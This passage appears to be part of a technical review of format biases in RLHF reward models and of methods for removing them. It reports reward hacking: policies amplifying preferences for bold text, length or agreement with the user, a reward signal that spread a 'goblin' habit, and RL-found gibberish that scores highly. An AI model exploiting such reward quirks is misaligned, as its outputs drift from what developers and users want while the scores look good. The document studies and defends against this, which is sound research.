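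These increases are modest. If the reward model had always preferred answers with bold text, and every prompt had the same 42.8% chance of producing one, choosing between two samples would have raised the share to 67%. Either differences in content decided most of the choices, or the language model used bold text almost always for some prompts and almost never for others, so best-of-n rarely had both kinds of answer to choose from.

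The researchers started from a version of Llama 3 that rarely used bold text, and compared three ways of training it with the reward model with both kinds of pairs. In offline DPO, the starting model answered all 60,000 prompts, and training used the best and worst answer to each. Iterative DPO split the prompts into three rounds of 20,000, and the newest policy wrote the answers in each round. PPO scored new answers throughout training. The last three columns are tests of quality: AlpacaEval's length-corrected win rate, grade-school maths problems and programming tasks.

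| Policy | Answers with bold text | Answers with lists | AlpacaEval | Maths | Code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% | 76.9% | 63.4% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% | 79.4% | 63.4% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% | 80.5% | 62.8% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% | 73.6% | 64.0% |

Iterative DPO used bold text more than six times as often as offline DPO, with the same number of prompts. Its first round, on a third of the data, produced about as much bias as the whole offline run. Offline DPO trains only on answers that the starting model wrote, almost none of which had bold text, while each round of iterative DPO starts from a policy that already uses more of it. Zhang and colleagues also made each new policy the reference for the next round. If every round reached its optimum, three rounds would multiply the odds of the favoured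 format by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$ three times, which is the same as one round with $\beta$ a third as large.

Small gaps are enough to produce changes of this size. The DPO runs used a $\beta$ of 0.1. At that setting, according to the formula, a gap of 0.25 would raise the share of answers with bold text from 0.4% to 4.2%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, 56% of people would prefer an answer with that advantage.

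It is harder to tell whether the policies improved. The AlpacaEval win rate tripled under iterative DPO, but the benchmark uses GPT-4 as its judge, which has a strong bias towards bold text. Maths results improved a little with DPO and got worse with PPO, and code results hardly moved, so formatting changed much more than maths or coding skill did.

The experiment shows that a small amount of biased data can create a format preference and that training exploits it. Ordinary data can evidently have the same effect. Another group had trained a policy from the same starting model by iterative DPO, with a reward model that learned from a larger set of ordinary preference data, and 41.5% of its answers contained bold text.

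### One format, whatever the user asks for

A prompt offset has no effect on the best policy because it is the same for every answer to a prompt. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe a similar-looking bias that does have an effect. In their data, each prompt asks for a particular kind of text, such as an advertisement or a technical article, and all the responses to it are of that kind. Nobody compares an advertisement with an article, so the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't constrain the difference between their scores. A reward model might score articles 2 points higher without increasing its training loss.

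The reward model reads the prompt and the response together, so it could attach those 2 points to either. The training data fits both cases equally well because, as Modrzejewski and Radzikowski show, any constant that a prompt's responses share cancels out in comparisons, even one that the model computes from what those responses have in common. The difference matters when a policy answers a request for an advertisement with an article. In this invented example, the advertisement is better by 0.5, and the level is 1 for advertisements and 3 for articles. The starting model writes both equally often, and $\beta$ is 1.

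| The level depends on | Score of the advertisement | Score of the article | Best policy writes an advertisement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| nothing (no bias) | 1.0 | 0.5 | 62% |
| the format that the prompt requests | 2.0 | 1.5 | 62% |
| the format of the response | 2.0 | 3.5 | 18% |

A score offset that depends only on the request cancels when responses to that request are compared. If the offset depends on the response's format instead, optimisation rewards the policy for using the higher-scoring format even when the request calls for another.

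To look for this bias, Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on a dataset of 50,000 prompts and responses with 20 requested formats. The model gave technical articles much higher scores than other formats. The researchers also had GPT-4 write five texts on healthy eating for a prompt that asked for an advertising phrase. The reward model scored the technical article highest, at −3.01, and the advertisement second, at −3.15. At $\beta = 1$ this difference of 0.14 would hardly matter, but at $\beta = 0.1$ the best policy would write the article four times as often as the advertisement.

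In another example, the prompt asked for a personal reflection on artificial intelligence, and the technical article again scored highest. In a third, which asked for a journal entry about the night sky, the article scored lowest and a poem scored highest. So the topic or the request must affect the score too, beyond any fixed bonus for technical articles.

Wang and colleagues say they noticed policies coming to prefer one format regardless of the request when they applied RLHF to commercial products. They give no figures, and their experiments don't measure how often a trained policy writes in the requested format. The mechanism is plausible, but the claim that policies drift toward one format relies on their report.

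### Correcting the level

Their remedy, prompt bias calibration, adds a second output $C(x)$ to the reward model. It reads the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the response begins, and learns to predict the average score of the responses. The loss gets an extra term with a small weight $\eta$, here 0.05:

$$L = -\log \sigma(r_c - r_r) + \eta \left[ (r_c - C(x))^2 + (r_r - C(x))^2 \right]$$

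In RLHF, the policy then trains on $r(x,y) - C(x)$.

Subtracting $C(x)$ can't remove the bias, because $C(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so subtracting it changes neither the ranking of two answers nor the best policy. Yet the corrected reward model ranked the texts on healthy eating differently, with the advertisement at −4.19 and the article at −5.76. The change must come from the extra term in the loss, which alters the network during training. That term penalises scores that are far from the score predicted from the prompt alone, which presumably discourages large differences in level between formats.

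Subtracting the offset can still help in practice, because training doesn't reach the optimum in one step. PPO compares each score with a prediction from its value network, and raises the probability of answers that beat the prediction. Suppose the value network predicts 0 for a prompt whose two answers score 5.2 and 6.2 because of an offset of 5. Both scores are far above the prediction, so PPO reinforces both answers until the value network learns to predict the higher scores. *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) proves that a prompt offset can change PPO's updates in this way, while DPO's updates stay the same. GRPO also avoids the problem, by subtracting the average of the sampled scores.

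Wang and colleagues also tested a combined version that separates quality from length with additional outputs. They trained policies from Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. The first two rows below are the reward models' ranking accuracy on RewardBench, and the others are the policies' results:

| Test | Ordinary training | Prompt correction | Prompt and length correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
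| RewardBench, chat | 89.7 | 74.0 | 88.2 |
| RewardBench, harder chat | 41.9 | 34.4 | 45.4 |
| MT-Bench (multi-turn chat, out of 10) | 3.09 | 2.98 | 3.67 |
| MMLU (academic questions) | 43.8 | 43.8 | 45.9 |
| DROP (questions about a text) | 29.5 | 31.6 | 31.6 |

With the prompt correction alone, the reward model did almost 16 points worse on ordinary chat, and the policy's MT-Bench score fell slightly. The combined version did better on most tests, but it also corrects for length, so the gains may have little to do with the requested format. None of these tests would show whether a policy has stopped answering every request with an article.

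### Habits that spread between prompts

The formula treats every prompt separately, but a real policy uses the same weights for all of them, so a habit that earns reward on some prompts can appear on others. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how ChatGPT increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins, with mentions of "goblin" rising by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the "goblin" mentions.

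OpenAI traced its models' habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to a reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets in its audit, the signal gave higher scores to outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" than to other outputs for the same problem. Training applied the signal only with the Nerdy personality, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without that personality. Outputs from one round of training became examples for later fine-tuning, which reinforced the habit. OpenAI removed the signal and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 still had the habit because its training had started before anyone found the cause.

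Reward models can give high scores to meaningless text. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to find nonsense that averaged 33.6 and 43.8 in two experiments with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which gave GPT-5's answers an average of 17.5. They used no KL penalty, so the result shows how far a score can diverge from quality, not what ordinary RLHF usually produces.

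## Can reward models be made less sensitive to format?

Training a policy can turn a small format gap into a habit that shows up in nearly every answer, so it makes sense to shrink the gap in the reward model first. Developers can retrain the reward model with different data or a different loss, or they can alter a finished model's internal numbers while it computes a score. Retraining takes GPU time and often needs a lot of machine-written text. Altering the internal numbers takes much less compute, but it only works if the model represents the unwanted preference separately from quality.

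### Penalising different scores for paraphrases

Wu and colleagues, who showed how badly paraphrases and misleading code comments disturb reward models, also tried to train one that copes better. They used the human ratings in HelpSteer2, so the model learned by regression. Llama 3 70B first wrote a paraphrase $\tilde{y}$ of every response $y$. If $s$ is the response's rating, the loss for one response is

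$$L = (r(x,y) - s)^2 + \alpha\,(r(x,y) - r(x,\tilde{y}))^2$$

The first term is ordinary regression. The second penalises any difference between the scores of a response and its paraphrase, regardless of which score is closer to the rating. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the weight of this penalty, and Wu and colleagues set it to 10.

A simpler way to use the same paraphrases is to treat them as extra training data with the original's rating, which gives the loss $(r(x,y) - s)^2 + (r(x,\tilde{y}) - s)^2$. Here is how the two losses differ for a response with a rating of 3:

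| Score of the response | Score of the paraphrase | Loss with extra data | Loss with the penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 3.2 | 2.6 | 0.20 | 3.64 |

The inconsistent scores have the lower loss with extra data, but the consistent scores have the lower loss with the penalty, even though both consistent scores are a full point too low.

The penalty also affects some features more than others. Suppose the score is a weighted sum, as in the simplified model of Moya and colleagues, and a paraphrase changes a spurious feature by $\delta$ but leaves the content alone. The two scores differ by $w_s\delta$, so the penalty is $\alpha w_s^2 \delta^2$, and minimizing it pushes $w_s$ towards zero without changing the weight on content. But the penalty doesn't reduce the weight on a feature that paraphrases leave unchanged. Wu and colleagues instructed Llama to keep the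 style of the text, so most paraphrases probably kept bullet points and headings, and the reward model could still favor them.

They compared the new model with one that had ordinary regression training on the same ratings. The table gives ranking accuracy on RewardBench, in percent, before and after the edits described earlier:

| Questions | Original inputs, standard → penalty | Edited inputs, standard → penalty | Drop, standard → penalty |
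| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat | 93.6 → 90.5 | 78.3 → 82.6 | 15.3 → 7.9 |
| Harder chat | 70.6 → 66.4 | 54.1 → 57.7 | 16.6 → 8.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 → 78.9 | 75.3 → 73.1 | 9.2 → 5.8 |
| Maths and code | 86.6 → 84.9 | 65.9 → 69.1 | 20.7 → 15.8 |

The drop in accuracy roughly halved for both kinds of chat. Of the 7.4 points by which the chat drop shrank, 4.3 came from higher accuracy on edited inputs and 3.1 from lower accuracy on the originals. On the safety questions, the new model was less accurate on both original and edited inputs, so the smaller drop there isn't an improvement. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model did worse there because HelpSteer2 contains no safety examples.

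They argue that accuracy on edited inputs is the better guide to quality, since models may have overfitted the original benchmark. The boxed answers in RewardBench's maths questions support this. But losing three or four points on chat still matters to a developer whose inputs look like the originals. Adding the paraphrases as extra data gave results in between, with 93.0% on the original chat questions and a drop of 12.2 points.

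The penalty also helped with edits very different from those used in training. On chat, the average drop for edits other than paraphrasing fell from 15.9 to 8.3 points, but the drop for paraphrases of the harder chat questions barely changed (6.6 to 6.4 points). The right and wrong answers to those questions often differ in a small detail, and a paraphrase may blur it, in which case more consistent scoring would not help.

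Wu and colleagues also tested the reward models by using them to select answers. Their starting language model wrote 64 answers to each prompt, each reward model selected the one it scored highest, and Llama 3 70B compared the two selections. They also fine-tuned the starting model on the selected answers and compared the resulting policies. The reward model with the penalty did better in every setting, winning up to 59% of comparisons.

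Automatic judges tend to favor long answers, so a repeat of the comparison used only pairs whose lengths differed by at most three tokens. The new model won 58% and 57% of pairs in the two best-of-n comparisons and 52% in the comparison between policies. Each figure comes from 100 to 250 pairs, so its standard error is 3 to 5 points, and the 52% could easily be an even split.

The method needs one paraphrase from a 70-billion-parameter model for every training response. It also scores two texts per example instead of one, which roughly doubles the compute needed for a training run.

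### Training on answers with one quality changed

A paraphrase only helps with the features it happens to change, and nobody has a complete list of the features that a reward model might exploit. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, start from the qualities that ought to matter, which are fewer and easier to name. Their method, Crome, adds two kinds of artificial pairs to UltraFeedback's roughly 60,000 preference pairs:

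- Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash names five qualities that make an answer good, such as factual accuracy and relevance. It then rewrites existing answers to be better or worse in one quality, with as few other changes as possible. An improved version becomes the chosen response in a pair with the original, and a degraded version becomes the rejected one.
- Two answers to the same question go under a different, unrelated question. Neither answers it, so the label is a tie.

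In the triangle example, Gemini might change "acute" to "obtuse" in the bulleted answer and keep the bullets. Both answers then have the same format, so the label can't depend on the bullets. To make a tie, the plain and bulleted answers about the triangle might both appear under a request for a soup recipe.

The loss adds a term for the ties to the usual Bradley–Terry loss:

$$L = -\sum_{\text{preferences}} \log \sigma(r_c - r_r) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{\text{ties}} \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\log \sigma(r_1 - r_2) + \log \sigma(r_2 - r_1)\right]$$

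The tie term is lowest when the two scores are equal, and $\lambda$ was 1 in all the experiments.

Adding ties to the training data shrinks a format preference, but it takes a great many of them to remove it. If a reward model's only input were whether an answer has bullets, and the bulleted answer won 65% of the ordinary pairs, training would produce a format gap of 0.6. With an equal number of ties between a bulleted and a plain answer, the best fit would be halfway between 65% and 50%, and the gap would fall to 0.3. With three times as many ties as ordinary pairs, it would fall to 0.15.

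Ties under unrelated questions may also leave the bias in place, because a reward model could learn to give every irrelevant answer the same low score and still add a bonus for bullets to relevant ones. Srivastava and colleagues therefore compared several kinds of tie. In one, Gemini rewrote the worse answer to match the content of the better one while keeping the worse answer's style. This targets format more directly, and it gave the best results on edited inputs. Ties under unrelated questions gave the best results on RewardBench itself. Every version with ties did better than a version without them.

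The main experiments used reward models built on Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, in one design that scored each response separately and another that compared two responses at once. The researchers rebuilt the edited version of RewardBench, with 23 edits, because Wu and colleagues hadn't released theirs. RRM in the table is an older method that uses answers to other questions as additional rejected responses.

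| Design | Training | RewardBench | Edited inputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scores each response | ordinary | 79.1 | 61.5 |
| Scores each response | RRM | 83.5 | 65.7 |
| Scores each response | Crome | 85.5 | 69.8 |
| Compares two responses | ordinary | 81.2 | 60.0 |
| Compares two responses | RRM | 82.5 | 64.7 |
| Compares two responses | Crome | 87.8 | 72.7 |

Crome, unlike the paraphrase penalty, also raised accuracy on the original inputs. For the design that scores each response, the gap in accuracy between original and edited inputs shrank only slightly, from 17.7 points with ordinary training to 15.7 with Crome, so most of the improvement is better judgement in general and only a little is better resistance to edits. The largest gain was on the safety questions, from 69.3% to 84.1%. On the harder chat questions, where a wrong answer often looks better than the right one, Crome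 scored lower than RRM (65.8% against 69.2%).

In the best-of-n test, Gemma 2 wrote up to 32 answers per prompt, each reward model picked one, and GPT-4 compared the picks. With 32 answers, GPT-4 preferred Crome's pick 44.8% of the time and the ordinary reward model's pick 21.9% of the time, and the rest were ties. Excluding ties, Crome won 67% of comparisons, the same as with four answers. GPT-4 has strong format preferences, so these results don't show whether Crome's picks had less markup.

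The same setup gave a more worrying result with harmful prompts. As the number of candidates rose from 2 to 32, the share of prompts on which the selected answer complied rose from 33% to 42% with the ordinary reward model. With Crome it rose less, from 32% to 39%.

Srivastava and colleagues also prove, for an idealised model, that the number of rewritten answers needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of spurious features. The proof assumes that each rewrite changes only one quality. They acknowledge that in practice a clearer answer is often longer, and the ties are partly meant to compensate for this.

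Crome takes a lot of computation. Gemini writes about ten altered versions of each original pair. A baseline reward model then filters out the pairs it already ranks correctly and with confidence, and the remaining training set is about 3.5 times the original size. Training takes 10 to 16 hours on eight high-end graphics cards. A smaller open model, Gemma 3 27B, can replace Gemini, but the gains are smaller. With Gemma's rewrites, the design that compares two responses scored 85.2 on RewardBench and 67.9 on edited inputs.

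### Removing a direction from the last hidden state

Fein and colleagues leave the training alone and edit a finished reward model just before its last layer. They assume that the hidden state encodes a trait such as wordiness as a direction, so that wordier answers lie further along it. To find the direction, they take two groups of answers that differ only in the trait and record the hidden state at the last token of each. They subtract one group's average from the other's and scale the result to length 1:

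$$p = \frac{\bar{h}^{+} - \bar{h}^{-}}{\lVert \bar{h}^{+} - \bar{h}^{-} \rVert}$$

The groups for length are correct solutions to the same maths problems, one group verbose and the other concise. The groups for hedging are the same answers with and without the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". About 500 examples from a question set are enough.

To correct a score, they remove the part of the hidden state that lies along $p$:

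$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the value used in most of the experiments, the hidden state has no component left in that direction. In the three-entry example from earlier, $W = (0.5, 1, 2)$, and a concise answer with hidden state $(2, -1, 0.5)$ scores 1. Suppose the direction for length is $p = (0.6, 0, 0.8)$ and a wordier version of the answer has the hidden state $(2.3, -1, 0.9)$, which is half a unit further along $p$ and scores 1.95. Removing $p$ turns both hidden states into $(1.04, -1, -0.78)$, so both answers score −2.04. Both scores are lower, which doesn't matter for ranking, and the gap of 0.95 between them is gone.

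Substituting $h'$ into the score gives $r' = (W - \alpha (W \cdot p)\,p) \cdot h$. In a reward model with a single linear last layer, the correction therefore only requires replacing the row $W$ once, and scoring takes no more computation than before.

The table shows what this did on the maths problems. The gap is the accuracy when the correct solution is verbose minus the accuracy when it is concise, in percentage points, and would be zero if length didn't matter:

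| Reward model | Gap before | Gap after | Accuracy on concise solutions, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAssistant (DeBERTa) | +34.2 | +0.8 | 49.5 → 45.8 |
| Allen Institute (Llama, 8B) | −25.0 | −6.4 | 81.2 → 81.9 |
| Skywork V2 (Llama, 8B) | −7.5 | −5.5 | 75.2 → 75.3 |
| Skywork V2 (Qwen, 8B) | −13.9 | −3.1 | 84.9 → 84.5 |
| Skywork V2 (Qwen, 0.6B) | −11.8 | −3.0 | 79.3 → 78.9 |

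The same procedure reduced a bias toward long solutions in one model and a bias against them in the others, because it removes the direction whether it raises or lowers the score. The Llama-based Skywork model hardly changed. The DeBERTa model ended up with almost no length bias but was wrong more than half the time, so removing the bias didn't make it useful for maths.

A length direction found using maths problems doesn't capture everything about how a reward model responds to length. Across the responses in RewardBench 2, removing it cut the correlation between score and length from 0.61 to 0.07 for the DeBERTa model, but raised it from 0.37 to 0.44 for the Allen Institute's model. The Allen Institute's model gave padded maths solutions lower scores but tended to score longer answers higher elsewhere. Removing the direction took away the penalty for padding but left the preference for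 longer answers.

The results were clearest for hedging. The edit cut the average accuracy lost by hedging a correct answer from 22.6 points to about zero. On academic questions, the Llama-based Skywork model had almost always scored correct answers higher when they were worded directly. After the edit, it did so 65% of the time when it had ranked the answers correctly and 34% when it hadn't. This is much closer to sensible behaviour. But a correct answer shouldn't score lower for lacking a hedge, and this now happens in about a third of the cases the model had ranked correctly, so selecting answers by this score would add unnecessary hedges.

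The effect of the correction also depends on its strength and on the model. In the test with confidence labels, removing the relevant directions at full strength raised the correlation between preferred confidence and ability from 0.18 to 0.39 for the Qwen-based Skywork model with 8 billion parameters. At one and a half times that strength, the correlation fell to 0.01. For the Llama-based Skywork model, full strength lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13. A developer would need to tune the strength $\alpha$ separately for each reward model.

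To check whether the edits hurt accuracy, Fein and colleagues ran RewardBench 2 again. The five models' average accuracy was 70.1% before the edits, 69.3% after removing the length direction and 70.1% after removing the hedging direction. They report that no edit made the models worse by a margin of five points. That margin is wide, because about five points separate the first model on the leaderboard from the fifth.

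They also tried the length correction in best-of-n with 64 answers per prompt. For open-ended prompts, they derived new directions from the longest and shortest of 64 answers to each of 293 prompts, then tested them on 512 others. The average absolute correlation between score and length among answers to the same prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04. On AlpacaEval's length-corrected comparison, the answers picked by four edited models had win rates of 51.5% to 54.4% against those picked by the unedited versions. The Allen Institute's model got worse after editing, with a win rate of 46.2%.

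For maths problems, the average accuracy of the selected answers rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. All of that gain came from the DeBERTa model, which went from 32.8% to 36.4%. The other four models changed by 0.2 points or less.

The experiment included an older correction that fits score as a function of length across all prompts together. On the open-ended prompts, it cut the correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04 when all answers were pooled, but raised it slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12, among answers to the same prompt. The second correlation is the one that matters for best-of-n, which chooses among answers to the same prompt.

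### Why the method fails on agreement with the user

Fein and colleagues used the same method on a reward model's tendency to agree with the user. They took the difference between answers that adopt the user's suggestion and answers that don't, and removed that direction. On a set of reasoning puzzles, this reduced how often the Qwen-based Skywork model with 8 billion parameters accepted a user's wrong suggestion, from 37% to 16%. It also reduced how often the model accepted a correct suggestion on questions it had got wrong, from 57% to 17%. The Allen Institute's model did worse in both respects on maths problems. It accepted wrong suggestions more often (89%, up from 76%) and correct ones less often (28%, down from 96%).

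The models seem to represent agreement with the user as one direction in their hidden states, whether or not the user is right, so removing that direction removes useful agreement along with the harmful kind. A linear classifier trained to separate agreement with a mistaken user from agreement with a correct one did little better than guessing for most of the models. For length and hedging, a classifier could usually separate the two groups almost perfectly, but mostly couldn't after a single direction was removed.

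Fein and colleagues call the biases that a single direction can fix "low-complexity". They didn't test markup, which ought to belong in that group because it is a surface property like length. But a reward model could also treat bullets as a sign of clear organisation, and then removing its preference for them would also remove some useful judgement.

### Switching off features for Markdown

Sun and colleagues, whose matched pairs appear earlier, tested this for markup. Their method, SteerRM, uses sparse autoencoders, which are networks that find features, in the reward model's early layers. Six popular reward models derive from Llama 3.1 8B, and other researchers had already trained and published autoencoders for it, so the method required no new training.

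The researchers ran 500 pairs of Markdown and plain answers through each reward model and averaged every feature's activation over the tokens of each answer. For feature $j$, let $\mu_j$ be the mean difference between the Markdown and plain versions, and $\sigma_j$ the spread of that difference across pairs. After rescaling both to lie between 0 and 1, they scored each feature by

$$\text{score}_j = \frac{\bar{\mu}_j}{\bar{\sigma}_j + \epsilon}$$

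where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A feature scores high if markup raises its activation both strongly and reliably. They kept the ten highest-scoring features from the first ten layers. One of the features they describe responds to the double asterisks that mark bold text. Most of the top candidates sat in layers 1 to 3, where language models tend to process the surface form of text.

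When the edited reward model processes an answer, software encodes the hidden states in those layers, sets the ten features to zero, and replaces the hidden states with the decoded result. It skips special tokens such as the end marker. Decoding is never exact. Before removing any features, Sun and colleagues found that replacing a layer's hidden states with their reconstructions changed scores by 0.65 to 1.14 on average, depending on the layer, which is a large change on the Bradley–Terry scale. Some of this error will cancel when the scores of two similar answers are compared, but not necessarily all.

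They tested the edit on RM-Bench, whose hard comparisons give the wrong answer the more elaborate style. These are the averages for the six models, worked out from the published results. The last row is for a cruder method, in which they computed the average difference between the hidden states of Markdown and plain answers and subtracted it from every hidden state:

| Version | Easy | Normal | Hard |
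| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unmodified | 88.1 | 74.2 | 46.2 |
| Ten features set to zero | 83.0 | 73.1 | 53.5 |
| Average difference subtracted | 41.7 | 52.1 | 60.8 |

Accuracy on the hard comparisons rose for every model, by between 3.4 and 10.3 points. Most of the loss on the easy comparisons is what a fair correction should produce, because a preference for markup had been raising the models' accuracy there. The small loss on the normal split, where both answers have the same style, shows that the correction also made the models slightly worse at judging answers.

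The three columns would be equal if presentation had no influence. The edit reduced the difference between easy and hard from 42 points to about 30, a little under a third. Correcting for Markdown can't remove part of the remaining difference, because the responses in many of the comparisons also differ in length.

Subtracting a fixed vector, the crude method, overcorrected the Skywork model, which went from favouring elaborate answers to favouring plain ones. Its accuracy became 20.8% on the easy comparisons and 81.5% on the hard ones. This shows that the crude method can fail, but not that debiasing requires sparse features, as Sun and colleagues conclude. Subtraction changes every token's hidden state even when the text contains no markup, whereas the projection of Fein and colleagues removes only as much of a direction as is present. Testing that projection on the same six models would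 show whether the autoencoder is needed.

Sun and colleagues also took the ten features they found for the Skywork model and switched them off in the other five. Accuracy on the hard comparisons rose in all five, but the side effects were larger. Tulu 3's accuracy rose from 33.9% to 62.3% on the hard comparisons but fell from 91.9% to 54.2% on the easy ones and from 73.8% to 63.4% on the normal ones. The features evidently exist in all these models, but in Tulu 3 they affect more than the preference for markup. Finding new features for each model avoids most of this loss and requires only the 500 pairs.

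Two further tests suggest that the method isn't limited to Markdown or to Llama. In the first, the method raised the accuracy of a reward model built on Gemma 2 from 39.1% to 44.8% on the hard comparisons, using autoencoders made for Gemma. In the second, adding polite phrases to the rejected answers lowered the Skywork model's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%, and switching off the politeness features raised it to 66.0%.

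### Neurons, length penalties and other training data

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, edit individual neurons. On 500 RewardBench examples, they found the neurons whose activity at the last token correlates most with a response's length, paragraph breaks, overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. They hold these neurons, fewer than 2% of the total, at their median values while the reward model scores a response.

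The effect on RM-Bench's hard comparisons was small. Accuracy rose from 45.7% to 47.6% for GRM, a reward model with 2 billion parameters, and fell from 49.8% to 49.0% for FsfairX. Subtracting 0.001 from the score for every character, a far simpler correction, raised FsfairX's accuracy on the hard comparisons to 59.6% and its overall average from 71.3% to 73.0%.

The order changed when Shinoda and colleagues trained policies. They had each version of GRM pick the best and worst of five answers to 60,000 prompts, and trained Llama 3 8B on these pairs by DPO. The figures below are win rates on AlpacaEval, with and without its correction for length:

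| Labels from | Length-corrected win rate | Uncorrected win rate | Average length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRM, unmodified | 37.5% | 47.5% | 2,193 |
| GRM with a length penalty | 44.5% | 40.2% | 1,571 |
| GRM with edited neurons | 41.9% | 50.1% | 2,201 |

The length penalty made the policy's answers 28% shorter, which improved one measure and worsened the other. The neuron edit improved both measures without shortening the answers. With Gemma 2 as the policy, the gains from the edit were smaller, and one of the four win rates fell slightly.

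*Preference Instability in Reward Models*, which describes the search for edits that reverse a ranking, also uses sparse autoencoders, but identifies the features that such edits activate. One version of its correction reduces those features to zero or below whenever the model scores an answer. The other trains a small additional component that computes a separate adjustment for each input. Both reduce the number of reversed preferences on tests of harmlessness and truthfulness without retraining the reward model.

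Several newer proposals change the training data instead. *Selective Tie Learning* adds ties between equally good responses, much as Crome does. *Patterning in Practice* keeps the existing pairs but reweights them based on estimates of how the model would respond to a small change in the mix (its "susceptibilities"). *RIGHTDIFF* trains a generative reward model to tell differences that matter from those that don't. *BiasReducer* contributes a demanding test, Arena-StyleConflict, made up of the 1,000 Chatbot Arena pairs described earlier.

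The table compares the methods whose results appear above:

| Method | Retrains the reward model? | What it targets | Tests include |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paraphrase penalty (Wu and colleagues) | yes | wording | edited RewardBench, best-of-64, a policy fine-tuned on selected answers |
| Crome (Srivastava and colleagues) | yes | anything outside the named qualities | RewardBench, edited RewardBench, best-of-n |
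| Removing a direction (Fein and colleagues) | no | length, hedging, answer position | RewardBench 2, best-of-64 |
| SteerRM (Sun and colleagues) | no | Markdown, politeness | RM-Bench |
| Neurons held at medians (Shinoda and colleagues) | no | length, paragraphs, overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks, bold text | RewardBench, RM-Bench, policies trained by DPO |
| Correcting unstable features (*Preference Instability in Reward Models*) | no, though one version trains an add-on | reversals after paraphrases, added phrases or planted trigger words | harmlessness and truthfulness benchmarks |
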